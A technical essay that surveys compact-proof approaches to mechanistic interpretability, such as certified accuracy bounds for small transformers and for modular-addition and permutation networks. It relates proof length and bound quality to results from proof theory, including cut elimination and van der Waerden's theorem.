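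Both matter for a proof. In the example with three 39s, the explanation combined with the average ratio predicts that 53.4% of the attention goes to 40. If the true share were 4 percentage points lower, most people would still call this a close match, but the lead of 1.5 would disappear. A stronger definition would require a fixed error limit for each layer that holds on every input. Those limits would have to be proved before they could serve as the error terms in a proof.

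A guarantee about accuracy also doesn't require a faithful explanation. Brute force proves a Max-of-K model's exact accuracy without explaining how the model works. Models with very different mechanisms can also have similar accuracy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) builds 600 transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers use six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and all are more than 96% accurate.

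They then compared the models' internal activations, using a score that is close to 1 when two models are as similar as two versions of the same algorithm. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The mechanisms therefore differ measurably, even though a lower bound of 96% on accuracy would hold for every model.

Sun and Toneva also write that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and cite a result that the same circuit can fit several algorithms and the same algorithm can fit several circuits. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which explanation is true. It matters less to someone who only wants a guarantee, since any explanation that leads to a good bound is enough.

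### Explanations that were never meant as proofs

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe in general terms how an explanation can yield a guarantee. A verifier program takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. They consider this a promising way to judge explanations, because requiring a tight bound favors accurate explanations and requiring a short computation favors simple ones. They also hold that an explanatory theory can be refuted but never proved true. The two positions are compatible because the verifier proves the bound, not the explanation.

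Ayonrinde and Jaburi value accuracy and simplicity, but they also value explanations that connect many different observations, appeal to general laws, or are useful for some other task. For example, researchers have tested explanations by using them to remove specific knowledge from a model or to build more robust classifiers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the proof method poorly on connecting different observations. They say induction heads do well on this because models seem to reuse them for many tasks, and the account of induction heads was useful long before anyone asked for its margin m.

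One can object that many good explanations were never meant as sketches of proofs and should not be judged as such. Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the models. The objection is a good reason not to rank all interpretability research by the bounds it produces. It does not refute premise 2, which concerns only cases where someone wants a guarantee. But researchers who explain a network for other purposes have no reason to record worst cases or to check that nothing else interferes, so whoever wants the guarantee will have to do most of that work.

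Gross and colleagues take the stronger view that the difficulties in finding such proofs are difficulties in understanding networks. This seems right for the input 40, 39, 39, 39, because we cannot tell from the explanation whether the direct path changes the answer. The view is less convincing for the constants D and W. A computer can find them by searching a table, and a researcher who has memorised both numbers hardly understands the model better than one who knows only that it copies.

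## Certified accuracy bounds for small transformers

The inequality with the constants a, b, D, W and E certifies one kind of input at a time. A bound on the model's accuracy has to account for all 16.8 million inputs, preferably with less work than running the model on each one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on their 151 models. Their results bear directly on premises 3 and 4, which require that the proof takes less computation than checking every input and that the bound rules something out.

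### One theorem for all weights, one run per model

Gross and colleagues call the program that computes a bound from a model's weights C. Q is their proof that for every model M of this design,

C(M) ≤ the true accuracy of M.

The complete proof for a model consists of Q and a record of every step C takes when run on that model. Q is the same for all models and short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

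An analyst in proof mining uses an extracted bound similarly, although this comparison is an inference. The analysis of Edelstein's theorem gives one formula for all maps, and the analyst fills in the modulus η of a particular map. The formula corresponds to C, the proof that it is correct to Q, and η to the weights. But the formula was extracted from an existing proof, whereas Gross and colleagues had to write C first and then prove Q. Q doesn't guarantee a useful bound, since a program that returns 0 for every model satisfies it.

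In the 2025 podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that Q was still a pen-and-paper proof, though one could write it in a proof assistant. Q also concerns exact real numbers, while the actual runs use floating-point arithmetic. Closing this gap would require bounding the rounding errors of both C and the model and subtracting those bounds from the result. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to be enough for this but leave it to future work.

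### Brute force and the cubic proof

In the brute-force proof, Q is trivial because C runs the model on every sequence and returns the true accuracy. This takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. Gross estimates the run time at a minute or a minute and a half.

The "cubic" proof takes its name from its cost, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on the result that mixing different smaller tokens is never worse than repeating the worst of them. To see why, leave token order aside, fix the largest token and the last token, and choose a wrong answer. The amount by which copying favours this answer over the right one is a weighted average over the four tokens, which we can write as a fraction:

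(sum of e^(attention score) × advantage) / (sum of e^(attention score)).

Suppose two of the tokens are smaller numbers, x and y, and consider two simpler sequences, one with x in both places and one with y in both. The mixed sequence's numerator is halfway between the numerators of the simpler sequences, and its denominator is halfway between their denominators. Its fraction therefore lies between their fractions, as 3/4 lies between 1/2 and 5/6. So if the model is right on both simpler sequences, it is also right on the mixed one.

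Repeating this step reduces every sequence to "pure" ones, which contain at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues also proved which orderings of a pure sequence can be worst, so C checks only two orderings in each case. The rules of their algorithm leave about 179,000 combinations of largest token, last token, third token and number of copies.

C then counts the full sequences these checks cover. Suppose the largest token is 40, the last token is also 40, and two of the other three positions hold smaller tokens. There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such sequences. If the pure sequences pass for 37 of the 40 smaller tokens, every such sequence whose smaller tokens are all among those 37 is correct, and C counts 3 × 37² = 4,107.

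The cubic proof gives an average accuracy bound of 95.3% in about 2^25 (34 million) operations. Brute force needs roughly four million times as many, and would get through only about four sequences in 34 million operations. Checking fewer cases reduces the count by a factor of only about 94. Most of the reduction comes from computing the attention, copying and direct tables once and then looking up their entries instead of running the model.

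According to Gross, the only part of the explanation this proof needs is that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token, so everything else can count as error.

### Below cubic cost

To find shorter proofs, Gross first set a limit on computation, then looked for the best way to handle each part of the model within it. One such limit was that computation should grow only with the square of the vocabulary size. With 64 tokens, this lets C go through all 4,096 pairs of tokens but not all 262,144 triples.

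The sub-cubic proofs therefore use the rest of the explanation. Since small tokens attract little attention, C sets a gap g and treats all tokens at least g below the largest one together, assuming the worst case for them. If a sequence contains a smaller token less than g below the maximum, C counts the sequence as an error. C also does separately some calculations that the cubic proof combines. For example, it finds the most that the direct path can add to each possible answer's score for any last token, and uses this figure for every maximum.

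Separating the questions takes little compute, but it can combine worst cases that never occur together. In a small example with invented numbers, there are two wrong answers, A and B, and two possible last tokens. The right answer wins if its total lead is positive.

| Wrong answer | Smallest lead from copying | Change from the direct path | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +2 or +5 | +3.5 |
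| B | 9 | −5 or −3 | −4 |

The smallest lead is 2 and the worst change is −5, so the simple method gives a bound of 2 − 5 = −3, which proves nothing. This bound is too low because it combines the lead over A with the change for B. The true minimum is 4 for both answers.

The "mean+diff" trick avoids most of this loss. It first adds the average change to each lead, which gives 5.5 for A and 5 for B, so the smallest is 5. It then subtracts the largest amount by which any change falls below its average, which is 1.5. The resulting 3.5 is enough to prove that the right answer wins, without C having to check a lead and a last token together. The trick works well when the change depends mainly on the answer and only slightly on the last token. It raised the average bound for Max-of-4 from 34.9% to 70.2%.

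The same kind of loss occurred when we squared a number and then took its square root, and the remedy is similar. The analyst passes a little more information from one step to the next, but not enough to make the calculation as long as before.

### Cheaper arithmetic

Some of the remaining computation goes into building the tables. The attention table, for example, is the product of two thinner matrices that share a dimension of 32, so computing it takes 64 × 64 × 32 = 131,072 multiplications. A low-rank approximation avoids this by keeping only the one or two largest components of the singular value decomposition. The proof then needs a bound on everything the approximation leaves out.

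How well this works depends on the error bound. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax, so only differences within a row matter. In a product of matrices A and B, the difference between two entries in the same row is a sum of entries of A, each multiplied by a difference within a row of B. This is at most the sum of those entries' absolute values, each multiplied by the largest difference within the matching row of B. C can compute this "max row-diff" bound without multiplying the matrices.

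With this bound or a similar one, the low-rank proof for attention guarantees an accuracy of at least 67.5%. If C uses only the singular values to bound the error, the guarantee drops to 28.4%. For the direct path, the same change lowers the guarantee from 63.3% to 0.0003%, which is fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million sequences.

| Proof | Average bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
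| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic with low-rank attention | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |

The low-rank proof is no shorter than the ordinary sub-cubic one in this table. At a vocabulary of 64, the computation needed to find and check the decomposition offsets what it saves, and a net saving would appear only in larger models. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound the copying table with less computation than multiplying it out. They suspect that this is because they don't understand how the model's matrices combine to produce copying.

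### Longer lists

These proofs are unnecessary for Max-of-4, since brute force takes about a minute and gives a better answer. Longer lists are a more serious test. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, including some for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and reused the same strategies. The cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes.

For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3, so enumeration is infeasible and the true accuracy is unknown. Random sampling puts it at about 99.5%. The proof guarantees a lower accuracy than this estimate, but it covers every possible sequence of 20 numbers. Premises 3 and 4 clearly hold for this model and task.

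The guarantee can also give dangerous cases more weight instead of measuring average accuracy. C divides the inputs into cases and bounds each one separately, so changing the weights doesn't change the argument. Gross expects this to work for other tasks, because nearly all such proofs begin by splitting the inputs into cases, though the bound may be much worse for the cases one cares about most.

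### How much a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding goes into a proof by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters one would still need to describe the model's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were right. To calculate it, they look for parts of the model that the proof treats as black boxes, listing only their outputs. A black box that returns two numbers for each of 64 tokens adds 128 to the unexplained dimensionality.

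The brute-force proof treats the whole model as a black box that returns 64 scores for each of 64^4 sequences, so it leaves 64^5 = 2^30 numbers unexplained. The cubic proof treats only the tables as black boxes. The three large tables and two small ones for token order have 12,800 entries, which rounds to the reported 2^14.

Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that short proofs require understanding. But part of the correlation probably follows from the definition, because a program that has to go through more unexplained numbers performs more operations.

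Their other test is more informative because it compares proofs of about the same length. Several sub-cubic strategies replace the attention table by its largest pattern, which is more faithful to some models than to others. The ratio of the largest pattern's size to the next one's measures this faithfulness, and it averages about 620. Among proofs of the same type, models with a higher ratio tend to have better bounds. In the type with the clearest trend, the bound as a share of the true accuracy is about 2 percentage points higher for each increase of 100 in the ratio. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between models, so other differences matter at least as much.

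A successful proof can also reveal something about the model. When Gross and colleagues replaced the direct path's contribution with its average over all last tokens, the bound hardly changed. They concluded that the contribution depends little on the last token.

### Modular addition

The Max-of-K models use only attention, while large language models also contain MLP layers, in which units called neurons each apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU to a weighted sum. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a one-layer transformer with 512 such neurons. The model adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11, and is correct on all 3,481 inputs. Its attention is fixed, so the interesting computation happens in the MLP.

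Earlier researchers found that such models represent each number as an angle on a circle. At frequency 12, for example, the number a becomes the angle ka, where k = 12 × 2π/59. For each possible answer c, the model must compute a score like cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. But these researchers treated the MLP as a black box and checked its outputs by running every input.

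Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under this curve. Its weights determine the rectangle's width and the angle φᵢ at which the curve sets its height.

To turn this into a bound, they split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear and easy to handle separately. For the other part, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance r from φᵢ its height differs from the rectangle's by at most 2r. They add up these possible errors over all the rectangles, then add a term for angles in the weights that don't quite match the formula. The bound holds for every a, b and c at once, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons. The limit on the slope is a modulus of continuity, so this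 is the kind of quantitative argument that proof miners often produce.

For the model's four frequencies, the upper bounds on the error range from 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors are between 3% and 5%. The bounds are loose mainly because neighbouring errors partly cancel, which Yip and colleagues didn't know how to show efficiently. They also trained 150 other models, and the neurons had the expected pattern of frequencies in 100 of the 151 models. Where the approximation was actually good in these 100, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

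These figures show that the MLP's output is closer to the integral than an uninformed guess would be. They don't show that the model picks the right answer, so none of them is an accuracy bound, and this case supports premise 2 better than premise 4.

The work also exposed a gap in an earlier explanation, through a statistical fit rather than a failed proof. That explanation implies that the model's scores contain an extra factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, so the model would hardly distinguish the right answer from the others in those cases. When Yip and colleagues fitted formulas with and without this factor to the actual scores, the first explained 86% of the variation and the second 98%. They traced the difference to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency, which boosts the right answer in exactly the cases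 where the factor is small.

### Combining permutations

In another follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), failed proofs did reveal gaps. The paper studied networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Their main task is to take two rearrangements of five objects and find the single rearrangement equivalent to performing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

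One group of researchers had argued that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Another had argued that each neuron recognises a set of rearrangements, such as those that move object 2 to position 4, and that the network combines this evidence. Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. The network places five points at equal distances from each other in four-dimensional space and represents each rearrangement by how it moves these points. Ideally, there is a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

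If a network follows this scheme exactly, its score for an answer z to the input x, y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. For the right answer, this is always the rearrangement that leaves everything in place. The right answer's score therefore exceeds the next-highest score by the same margin on every input, and running the network once is enough to find that margin.

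A real network follows the scheme only approximately. The program that computes the bound takes the network's weights and a description of which neuron belongs to which pair, and it works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the scheme exactly.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin with one run.
3. For each input, it bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
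4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

As with Max-of-K, the result is a valid lower bound even if the description is wrong. The program takes 0.75 seconds on average, while brute force takes 2.20. Saving a second and a half is of no practical use, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of rearrangements instead of the cube, so the advantage would increase for larger groups.

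Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and obtained bounds of at least 95% for 45 of them. The average bound was only 50.4%, because about half of the networks had a bound of 0%. They inspected these failures and found two ways in which many of the networks departed from the scheme. In some, the neurons did not all measure the points along the same direction. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had ended in a worse solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The 55 networks with neither defect had an average bound of 91.7%, which implies that the other 45 averaged about zero.

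This is the clearest case in which trying to prove a bound showed that an explanation was incomplete. All 100 networks had the properties the two earlier groups described, so checking only those properties would have revealed nothing unusual.

Wu and colleagues also tried to prove bounds from the older explanation, which is based on sets of rearrangements, but the bound was 0% for every network. That explanation doesn't specify many of the weights, so a worst-case proof has to allow for choices that fit it but would make a network perform badly. Still, the older explanation contains correct observations, and Wu and colleagues concede that their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A bound of zero may therefore mean only that nobody has found a good proof, although a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation.

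Ablation-style tests have the opposite weakness, because they can seem to support a false explanation. The researchers who proposed the older explanation had tested it by changing activations inside a network, and the results fitted it. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it.

### From guarantees to grades

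Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way to grade explanations, because proofs are so hard to get. One intended use is to check explanations that AI systems write. When a language model labels the neurons of another model, it is difficult to know how much to trust the labels. If it had to produce a proof instead, it could not raise its grade just by sounding convincing.

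The three projects also showed Gross which parts of the work carry over to new tasks. A proof has to explain how an idealised network computes the right answer and why the real network is close to it. The idealised network was different for each task, but the tedious steps for bounding its distance from the real one, which Gross had feared were specific to Max-of-K, were the same in the other two projects. Gross also concluded that nonlinear parts such as MLP layers are the hardest to compress and need the most attention. These conclusions come from three small mathematical tasks, two of which are closely related, since a symmetry that Yip found in the modular addition models inspired the work on groups.

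*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, published in June 2026 with Gross as one of two contact authors, tries to avoid inventing a new idealised network for each task. It studies TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network trained to describe the activations of many layers at once as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In principle, one can turn any crosscoder into a proof by calculating how well the model would perform if the crosscoder's description were exact, and then bounding the description's error layer by layer.

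Such a proof must treat each feature separately, rather than each piece of text, to need less computation than brute force. This works only if features don't interact. In an MLP layer, they interact whenever several of them feed the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature supplies only 30% of the total input a neuron receives from features. By penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training, the researchers raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in the crosscoder's error.

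Even so, they obtained useful bounds only for individual MLP layers, not for the whole model. They had expected this and consider the measure of interaction their main result. Gross had predicted in the interview that the bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous.

Other recent work seeks guarantees narrower than a bound on a whole model's accuracy. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes attaching explicit certificates to mechanisms extracted from a transformer one block at a time. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, that hold for all small changes to a given input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes failed attempts to extract checkable circuits from trained models, then presents models built so that a solver can check their circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*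 (August 2026) noted that the methods of Gross and colleagues and of Hadad and colleagues still work only on small models.

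## Proof length and the quality of the bound

For lists of 20 numbers, a proof that takes under two minutes replaced an enumeration that nobody could carry out. Premise 3, that checking a proof takes less work than checking every input, depends on savings like this. Logicians know a good deal about what produces such savings, because they can compare proofs that use lemmas with proofs of the same theorems that use none.

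### Proofs without lemmas

A lemma is a statement that someone proves once and then uses to prove something else. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. It combines a proof of A with a proof of C from A into a proof of C, and A disappears from the result. In 1935 Gentzen proved that cuts are never necessary in pure logic. His procedure, cut elimination, turns any proof into one without lemmas. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) explains that every formula in the new proof is a part of the theorem, possibly with particular terms in place of its variables.

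The new proof can be much longer. If a proof uses a lemma twice, the lemma's own proof uses another lemma twice, and so on for ten levels, then the innermost proof has to appear 2^10 = 1,024 times. This growth is exponential, but Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in the 1970s that it can be faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979) gives a formula that can be proved with lemmas in at most 253 lines, but that takes at least 10^19,200 clauses to prove by resolution, a method that many automated provers use.

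### A claim that takes 65,536 steps

*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) presents the standard example. We know only that 0 has a property P and that if a whole number x has P, so does x + 1. We want to prove that 65,536 has P. We may use ordinary facts about addition and powers of 2, but not mathematical induction for P, which would prove this immediately. The direct proof goes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on, in 65,536 steps.

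The short proof needs a new definition. A number x is "good at level 1" if adding 2^x to any number with P gives another number with P.

1. The number 0 is good at level 1, because adding 2^0 = 1 preserves P.
2. If x is good at level 1, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice.

These are the same two facts we started with, but about goodness instead of P, so we can repeat the construction. A number x is good at level 2 if adding 2^x to any number good at level 1 gives another number good at level 1. The same two arguments work at every level. If x is good at some level, then 2^x is good at the level below, because 0 is good there and we can add 2^x to it. Below level 1, "good" means having P.

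We start with 0 at level 5. Then 1 is good at level 4, 2 at level 3, 4 at level 2 and 16 at level 1, so 65,536 has P. This takes nine lemmas and five steps down. Two more lemmas and one more step would reach 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

Lemmas about particular numbers would not help. Without a lemma that contains a "for all", a proof can use the rule "if x has P, so does x + 1" only for particular values of x. Suppose it never uses the rule for x = 1,000, and let P be the property of being at most 1,000. Then 0 has P, and every instance of the rule that the proof uses is true, but 65,536 doesn't have P. So the proof can't be correct. The same argument works for every other number below 65,536.

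The depth to which the lemmas nest "for all" and "if … then" matters most. Buss proves that the tower of exponentials can be almost as high as this depth, which nearly matches the known upper limit.

### Lemmas and concepts

Nobody seems to have compared these results with explanations of networks, so the comparison here is an inference. The direct proof handles each number separately, as brute force handles each input. "Good at level 1" is like a concept in an explanation. It appears in neither the assumptions nor the conclusion, someone had to think of it, and one argument about it replaces a great many cases. For Max-of-K, the lemma that mixing different smaller tokens is never worse than repeating the worst one serves the same purpose.

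In the interview with Filan, Gross suggested that if a language model treats two capitalisations of a word alike, one argument can cover both versions of a text. Gross expected that most existing explanations more complicated than this would ruin the bound.

For a fixed network, lemmas can shorten a proof at most exponentially, not by a tower of exponentials as in the example with P. This is because checking every input is already a proof, and each additional token only multiplies the length of that proof by the size of the vocabulary.

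The pigeonhole principle is a closer comparison. If n + 1 objects go into n boxes, some box contains at least two. For any particular n, a computer could check this by listing all arrangements. According to *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, the length of a proof with lemmas can grow like a power of n, whereas proofs without lemmas grow exponentially. This saving would be more than enough for premise 3, but the pigeonhole principle has a very regular structure, and a trained network may not.

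Large savings also seem to be rare in ordinary mathematics. Aryal measured proofs in mathlib, the main library of the proof assistant Lean, and found that 74% of their intermediate claims are used only once, so they don't shorten anything. Reusing repeated steps could halve the length of only about 2% of the proofs, though a few proofs would become 2^300 to 2^450 times longer without their intermediate claims. Aryal counted only exact repetitions within a proof, so the analysis leaves out the savings from general lemmas that mathematicians apply to many different cases.

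### What extraction costs

The example with P also contains a hidden number. Suppose 0 has P and 65,536 doesn't. Then some x has P but x + 1 doesn't. The direct proof gives a list of candidates for x, 0 to 65,535, and for any such P at least one of them works.

Jacques Herbrand proved in 1930 that such a list always exists when pure logic proves "there exists an x with A(x)" and A contains no further "for all" or "there exists". The list consists of finitely many terms t₁, …, t_k for which "A(t₁) or … or A(t_k)" is true by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. Logicians call this statement a Herbrand disjunction. Berger's three candidates come from one, with the extra assumption that no successor is 0. Kohlenbach notes that Statman's result also applies to the number of terms, so the list can be enormous.

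The functional interpretation doesn't have to write out this list. One lemma is that if x is good at level 1, so is x + 1. A challenge to the conclusion is a number y that has P although y + 2^(x+1) doesn't. The backward function has to turn this into a challenge to the assumption, so it tests the midpoint, y + 2^x. If the midpoint has P, it becomes the new y. Otherwise y stays the same. Both cases halve the gap, so this is binary search. Starting with the gap from 0 to 65,536, it takes 16 tests to find a number that has P although the next number doesn't.

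One more level makes the program's text only slightly longer, but the program then searches the gap from 0 to 2^65,536, which takes 65,536 tests. So a short program can take a very long time to run.

Hernest and Kohlenbach (2003), in *A Complexity Analysis of Functional Interpretations*, prove that the text of an extracted program grows only in proportion to the size of the proof, and that the extraction time grows at most with the cube of that size. Growth is this slow because the functional interpretation goes through the proof piece by piece and combines the functions for each lemma, whereas cut elimination rebuilds the whole proof.

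Hernest and Kohlenbach don't analyse how long the extracted programs take to run, but they point out that normalising a program, which means carrying out substitutions until none are left, brings the enormous growth back. An analyst who only wants a bound can often avoid this by working out majorants from the program's structure.

Hernest and Kohlenbach's result therefore doesn't settle premise 3, because it leaves out the number of operations the program C performs, which is how Gross and colleagues measure length. The text of C could be very short even for brute force, since "run the model on every input and count" takes only a few lines.

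### A short proof with a poor bound

A short proof can also give a very poor bound. The best-known example is Bartel van der Waerden's 1927 proof of a theorem about colouring numbers. For every k there is an N such that, however we colour the numbers from 1 to N with two colours, some k evenly spaced numbers have the same colour. The theorem holds for any fixed number of colours.

For k = 3 and two colours, the smallest such N is 9. Eight numbers are not enough, as we can see by colouring 1, 2, 5 and 6 red and 3, 4, 7 and 8 blue. To prove that 9 is enough, a computer can check all 512 colourings. Van der Waerden's method avoids this check but only shows that 325 is enough:

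1. Divide the numbers from 1 to 325 into 65 blocks of five. A block has 32 possible colourings, so two of the first 33 blocks, A and B, have the same colouring. Let C be the block that is as far after B as B is after A.
2. Two of the first three numbers in A have the same colour, say red. The number that continues their spacing is also in A. If it is red, we have three evenly spaced red numbers.
3. If it is blue, the number in the same place in B is also blue. Now look at that place in C. If the number there is blue, the three numbers in this place are blue and evenly spaced. If it is red, it is evenly spaced with the first red number in A and the second red number in B.

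The argument covers all 2^325 colourings with a few cases, but its bound is 36 times too large. With three colours, the correct answer is 27, and the same method gives a bound with more than 14,000 digits. The bound grows this quickly because the method has to treat each possible colouring of a block as a new colour and then form blocks of blocks, so the number of possible colourings at one stage depends exponentially on the block size from the previous stage.

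Van der Waerden's proof gets from k to k + 1 evenly spaced numbers by using the theorem for k with a huge number of colours. The proof is therefore a double induction, on the length k and on the number of colours. According to *Historical Background and Importance*, a section of an online textbook, this is why the bound grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually overtakes every primitive recursive function.

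Proving a theorem in a different setting doesn't necessarily give a better bound. Hillel Furstenberg and Benjamin Weiss later proved van der Waerden's theorem with topology, and Jean-Yves Girard modified their proof. A logical analysis showed that Girard's version has exactly the same steps as van der Waerden's proof, apart from the setting.

Shelah's *Primitive Recursive Bounds for Van Der Waerden Numbers* (1988) gave a proof without the double induction. The new bound was still enormous, growing roughly like the sequence 2, 4, 65,536, …, where the number after n is a tower of n twos. Timothy Gowers lowered the bound again in 2001, to 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^(k+9))))) for two colours. Both improvements came from new ideas, not from checking more cases, though Shelah's paper has 15 pages and Gowers's has more than a hundred.

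As with the small transformers, a short argument gives a loose bound and a full check gives the exact answer. But van der Waerden's bound grows so fast mainly because the proof uses a strong form of induction, whereas the transformer bounds are loose mainly for a different reason. Kohlenbach gives another example, the infinitary pigeonhole principle, which states that if we colour the natural numbers with finitely many colours, at least one colour occurs infinitely often. This seems obvious, but it implies a form of induction strong enough to produce bounds with any primitive recursive growth.

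The proofs for Max-of-K need no such principle. Their bounds are loose because they assume the worst about every part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. A mathematician might therefore improve van der Waerden's bound by finding a proof with weaker induction, while an interpretability researcher has to learn more about the model. However, the proof that 325 is enough is also wasteful in much the same way as assuming the worst, because it requires two blocks that agree in all five places but uses at most three of them.

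### Does a shorter proof show more understanding?

Gross told Filan that one can't find reasonably short proofs about a network without understanding it. Whenever Gross got stuck trying to shorten a proof, a closer look revealed something Gross had not understood. The example with P fits this view, since the short proof contains an idea the long one lacks.

However, some short proofs explain very little. To prove that 30,031 is not prime, we can write down 59 × 509 and multiply. This doesn't tell us why 30,031 has these factors. Finding them was the hard part, but Gross deliberately counts only the work of checking a proof, not the work of finding it. A proof about a network could likewise contain a complicated string that a computer found by search, as long as the proof is quick to check.

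Longer proofs can also be easier to understand. An intermediate claim that is used only once makes a formal proof slightly longer, but mathlib contains many such claims because they organise the argument. A proof can even be longer while leaving less of a model unexplained, as happened with low-rank attention for Max-of-4.

Length also depends on the rules of the proof system. *Explosion and Cut Required* describes an inference by the philosopher George Boolos whose derivation is far too long to write down in a standard system of first-order logic. It is easy to write down in second-order logic, which allows "for all properties" as well as "for all numbers". *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) changes the rules for "for all" and "there exists" so that single steps can be invalid. The changed system still proves only true statements. Some of its lemma-free proofs are shorter than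 ordinary ones by more than any fixed number of exponentials, even though they require no better understanding of the theorem.

Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, partly answers this objection. A proof in one of the commonly used systems for first-order logic with lemmas can be translated into any other with at most polynomial growth in length. Logicians usually ignore polynomial differences, but Gross and colleagues can't, because the difference between their cubic and sub-cubic proofs is polynomial.

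In a proof assistant that can run programs, brute force might be a one-line proof, so Gross proposes using a first-order system or measuring checking time instead of length. Checking the one-line proof would still take as long as running the model on every input.

Operation count is only one measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that these measures can rank explanations differently. Brute force, for example, is very simple by program length but very complex by operation count. They consider it an open question which measure interpretability should use.

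Gross prefers to count operations because the aim is to compress the whole computation on all inputs, not just the description of the network. If a network always finds the largest number, "it computes the maximum" is a very short description of its behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the network's weights do so, and a proof has to establish that they do. Causal scrubbing has the opposite problem, because it counts the whole network as a perfect explanation of itself, but a proof based on that explanation would be as long as a brute-force proof.

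Gross also proposes a scale for proof length. Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights times the number of inputs. A very good explanation would reduce this to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, so that the verifier goes through each set once. The work on modular addition came close to this for the MLP. Gross thinks that most current interpretability does very badly by the standard of proofs, but adds that it may have other aims, such as discovering meaningful structure.

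A long proof is weak evidence that nobody understands the network, because there may be no shorter one. Filan suggested grading interpretability work by how far its proofs get from the brute-force trade-off between length and bound quality towards a perfect bound with a proof of zero length. Gross objected that no proof could cover much of this distance, so the fair comparison is with the best possible proofs. We don't know what those are. Pudlak explains that logicians can prove that a theorem has no short proof only if the theorem is artificial or the proof system is very weak.

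These questions matter for Gross's plan to grade explanations that AI systems write. Aryal compared mathlib with a sample of proofs from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Intermediate claims make the proof longer in 40% of the OpenAI proofs, compared with 13% in mathlib. The OpenAI proofs also achieve only 31% of the savings available from reusing repeated steps, compared with 73% in mathlib. Without proofs that call automated tactics, those figures are 55% and 86%. AI systems can therefore write correct proofs that are longer than necessary, and grading by length would penalise this.

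But other programs can shorten such proofs afterwards. Aryal mentions one, ProofOptimizer, that more than halves the length of proofs on competition problems. This could improve a grade based on length without anyone understanding more. It would make little difference on Gross's scale, because halving a proof's length doesn't change how that length grows with the number of weights and inputs.

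## Why worst-case errors grow through a network

A short proof about a network can still be useless, because the accuracy it guarantees may be zero. Premise 4 requires the combined bound to rule something out, which an accuracy bound of zero doesn't do. Proof miners seldom have to worry about this. Van der Waerden's method gives a number with more than 14,000 digits where the correct answer is 27, but it still proved that some finite number is enough. In a network, once the bound on the error in the scores exceeds the right answer's lead, the proof can't guarantee that answer, whether the bound is too large by a factor of two or a million.

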